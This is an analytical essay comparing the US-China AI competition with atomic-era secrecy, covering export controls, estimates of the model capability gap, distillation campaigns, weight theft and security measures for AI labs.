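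In AI, chips and data centres take the place of uranium and plutonium plants. The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's computing power for advanced AI, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy journal. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. American export controls are meant to keep such chips from China, much as Groves tried to keep uranium from Moscow. The controls have a better chance of working, because very few companies can make advanced chips, while geologists found uranium almost as soon as they looked for it.

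Chips are harder to control than uranium in other ways, however. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, which was never possible with the reactors at Hanford. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists remote access and smuggling among the ways Chinese developers get round the controls. The amount of computing a model needs can also fall. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of the calculations for attention about tenfold. Bomb designers could also use less plutonium, but only within limits set by its critical mass.

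Atomic espionage had no equivalent to copying a model's weights, which are the finished product. The Soviet Union needed almost four years to turn a description of the American bomb into a working bomb. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips and suitable software, and could make unlimited copies. The weights are also easy to carry. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, which at one byte each would fit on a single hard drive. But a thief would not learn how to train the next model, so the copy would lose much of its value as better models appeared.

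### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models use different tests and different units. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, the research institute Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all express the gap in months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarises AISI's analysis. Bloomberg Intelligence compares performance in per cent, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Some estimates in the table cover only open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The leading open-weight models are Chinese.

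| Date | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on an index of many tests | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance of Chinese and US models | 6 per cent |
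| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI ran the broadest recent government test. According to Digital Today, it used nine sets of problems in five fields and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, then made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, at its release, the model beat the newest American models at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it trailed only two American models, both very recent. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

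Hacking tests gave a different picture a week later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, but it shows that a model can nearly match its rivals on common tasks and fall well short on the hardest.

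In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a lagging model usually falls between two earlier ones, so its lag also depends on which of them it is compared with. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which puts it about eight months behind if compared with GPT-5 and about five if compared with Opus 4.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every test is tied to a particular period, so a single set of tests cannot track the gap over many years.

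Percentages are harder still to interpret. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, so adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink it without changing either model.

The most recent figure suggests the opposite, but it is a warning about the future gap rather than a measurement. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Together, the tests of 2026 suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months, less on everyday coding and more on the most difficult work. They mostly compare publicly available models, so the gap between the companies' best internal models could be larger or smaller.

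### How Chinese companies have narrowed the gap

Chinese companies have done a good deal of original research. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company trained it, not to copying. Moonshot developed its own way of making many AI agents work together.

Published work helps both sides. Chinese companies built on Google's 2017 paper, and many now release their methods and weights. Fedasiuk notes that American laboratories train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models too.

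Staff moves are the least documented channel. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI specialists to the United States fell by 89 per cent. This suggests that America is attracting less foreign talent, but it does not show how much knowledge leaves with people who go elsewhere. People who leave cannot take all the knowledge with them, as Britain found when its Los Alamos veterans came home.

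The best-known channel is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. All the major laboratories use it on their own models. American companies object when rivals use disguised accounts to distill their models.

The strongest official finding dates from September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had made millions of requests to American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies had bought subscriptions in bulk and used intermediaries to hide where the requests came from, and they called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

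China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University, describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft. The agencies' finding carries more weight than a competitor's allegation but less than a court's verdict. Fedasiuk accepts that the fraud happened but doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. He expects that ending it would slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

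Other claims are less well established. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get round its restrictions. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for this accusation. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which would leave a copier with fewer good answers to train on. But Moonshot may have put more effort into other skills. Fable 5 also came out only in June, so copying it could explain only the last few weeks of work on Kimi K3.

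In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working for Google, he had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres and secretly become involved with two Chinese technology companies. The files contained design information, like most of what the atomic spies passed on.

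No theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, apparently through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic had offered the model to only about 40 companies. Using a model this way does not give the user its weights. But in March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and Meta could not get them back.

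How much time any of this saves depends on what holds the Chinese companies back, as the wait for plutonium held back the Soviet bomb. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and lack mainly computing power, though it competes with them and so has an interest in saying this. But in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also thinks export controls are working. If they are right, the most valuable secrets are those that reduce the computing a model needs. Distillation does this, because a rival can train its model on good answers without repeating all the work behind them.

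### What security could protect

The table gives a rough judgement for each channel.

| Channel | Public evidence | What security could protect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | Strong | Nothing |
| Published work | Strong | Only what companies decide not to publish |
| Staff moves | Weak | Details of current projects, but not general skill |
| Distillation | Official finding; disputed by China | A model's hidden reasoning and access in bulk, but not its ordinary answers |
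| Theft of design files | A conviction | Most files, though not what employees remember |
| Theft of weights | No public case from a leading closed model | Probably most attempts, except by the most capable states |

Weights are the easiest secret to protect, because there are few copies and each is very large. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

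1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" defines five levels of security, the fifth of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that no company could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require government help. Stalin's government gave atomic intelligence that kind of priority after Hiroshima, and it already had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

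In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to its model weights and limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. With a limit of one megabyte a second, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take more than a month. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop the most sophisticated insiders.

Limits on data do little to protect research ideas, since an employee can explain an idea in conversation. Companies therefore also restrict who knows what. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened staff vetting and limited sensitive projects to approved employees, who had to confirm that colleagues were also approved before discussing the work with them. The Manhattan Project used a similar system, called compartmentation, but it did not stop Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviets.

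AI companies also have weaker vetting powers than the postwar atomic programme had, because a private company cannot order a federal clearance investigation for employees who handle only its own secrets. A company that refused to hire people with ties to China would lose many loyal researchers, much as a strict rule against communist ties would have kept Oppenheimer out of Los Alamos.

Distillation is harder to stop than either kind of theft, because the company is selling the model's answers. It can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but the American agencies say Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when one closes. Fedasiuk thinks a complete ban would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn answers into training data.

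### Differences that weaken the comparison

The American government owned the atomic secrets and decided who could see them. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) points out that private companies hold the technology, the expertise and most of the investment in AI. He thinks it is too late for any government to monopolise its development. These companies also have to earn money from their models, so they sell them around the world, whereas Groves had no customers and could keep everyone outside the project away from its product.

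AI progress also has no single event equivalent to the Soviet bomb test of 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union either had a working bomb or it did not, but a Chinese model can be ahead at one task and months behind at another. The United States has never had a monopoly in AI as it did in atomic weapons, only a lead that changes with each release. That lead is easier to track than Soviet progress on the bomb was. American intelligence missed the start of Kurchatov's first reactor in 1946, while the British and American institutes published their tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release. Neither government can be as sure about models that the other country's companies have not released.

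Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, whereas the Soviet Union did not publish its bomb design. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open release as part of a Chinese strategy to spread AI quickly through the economy despite a shortage of advanced chips. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that this cheaper alternative could undercut the American bet on the most advanced models. Open release also changes what happens when a lead ends. By 1964, nearly two decades after Hiroshima, only five countries had tested an atomic bomb. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can use the model, including criminals, and nobody can recall the copies.

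The atomic case is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lead will last, but it is more useful for judging what remains of a lead after a rival catches up technically. In 1955, the United States still had many times more bombs than the Soviet Union. Similarly, if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could still run far more copies of its own as long as it kept most of the world's computing power.
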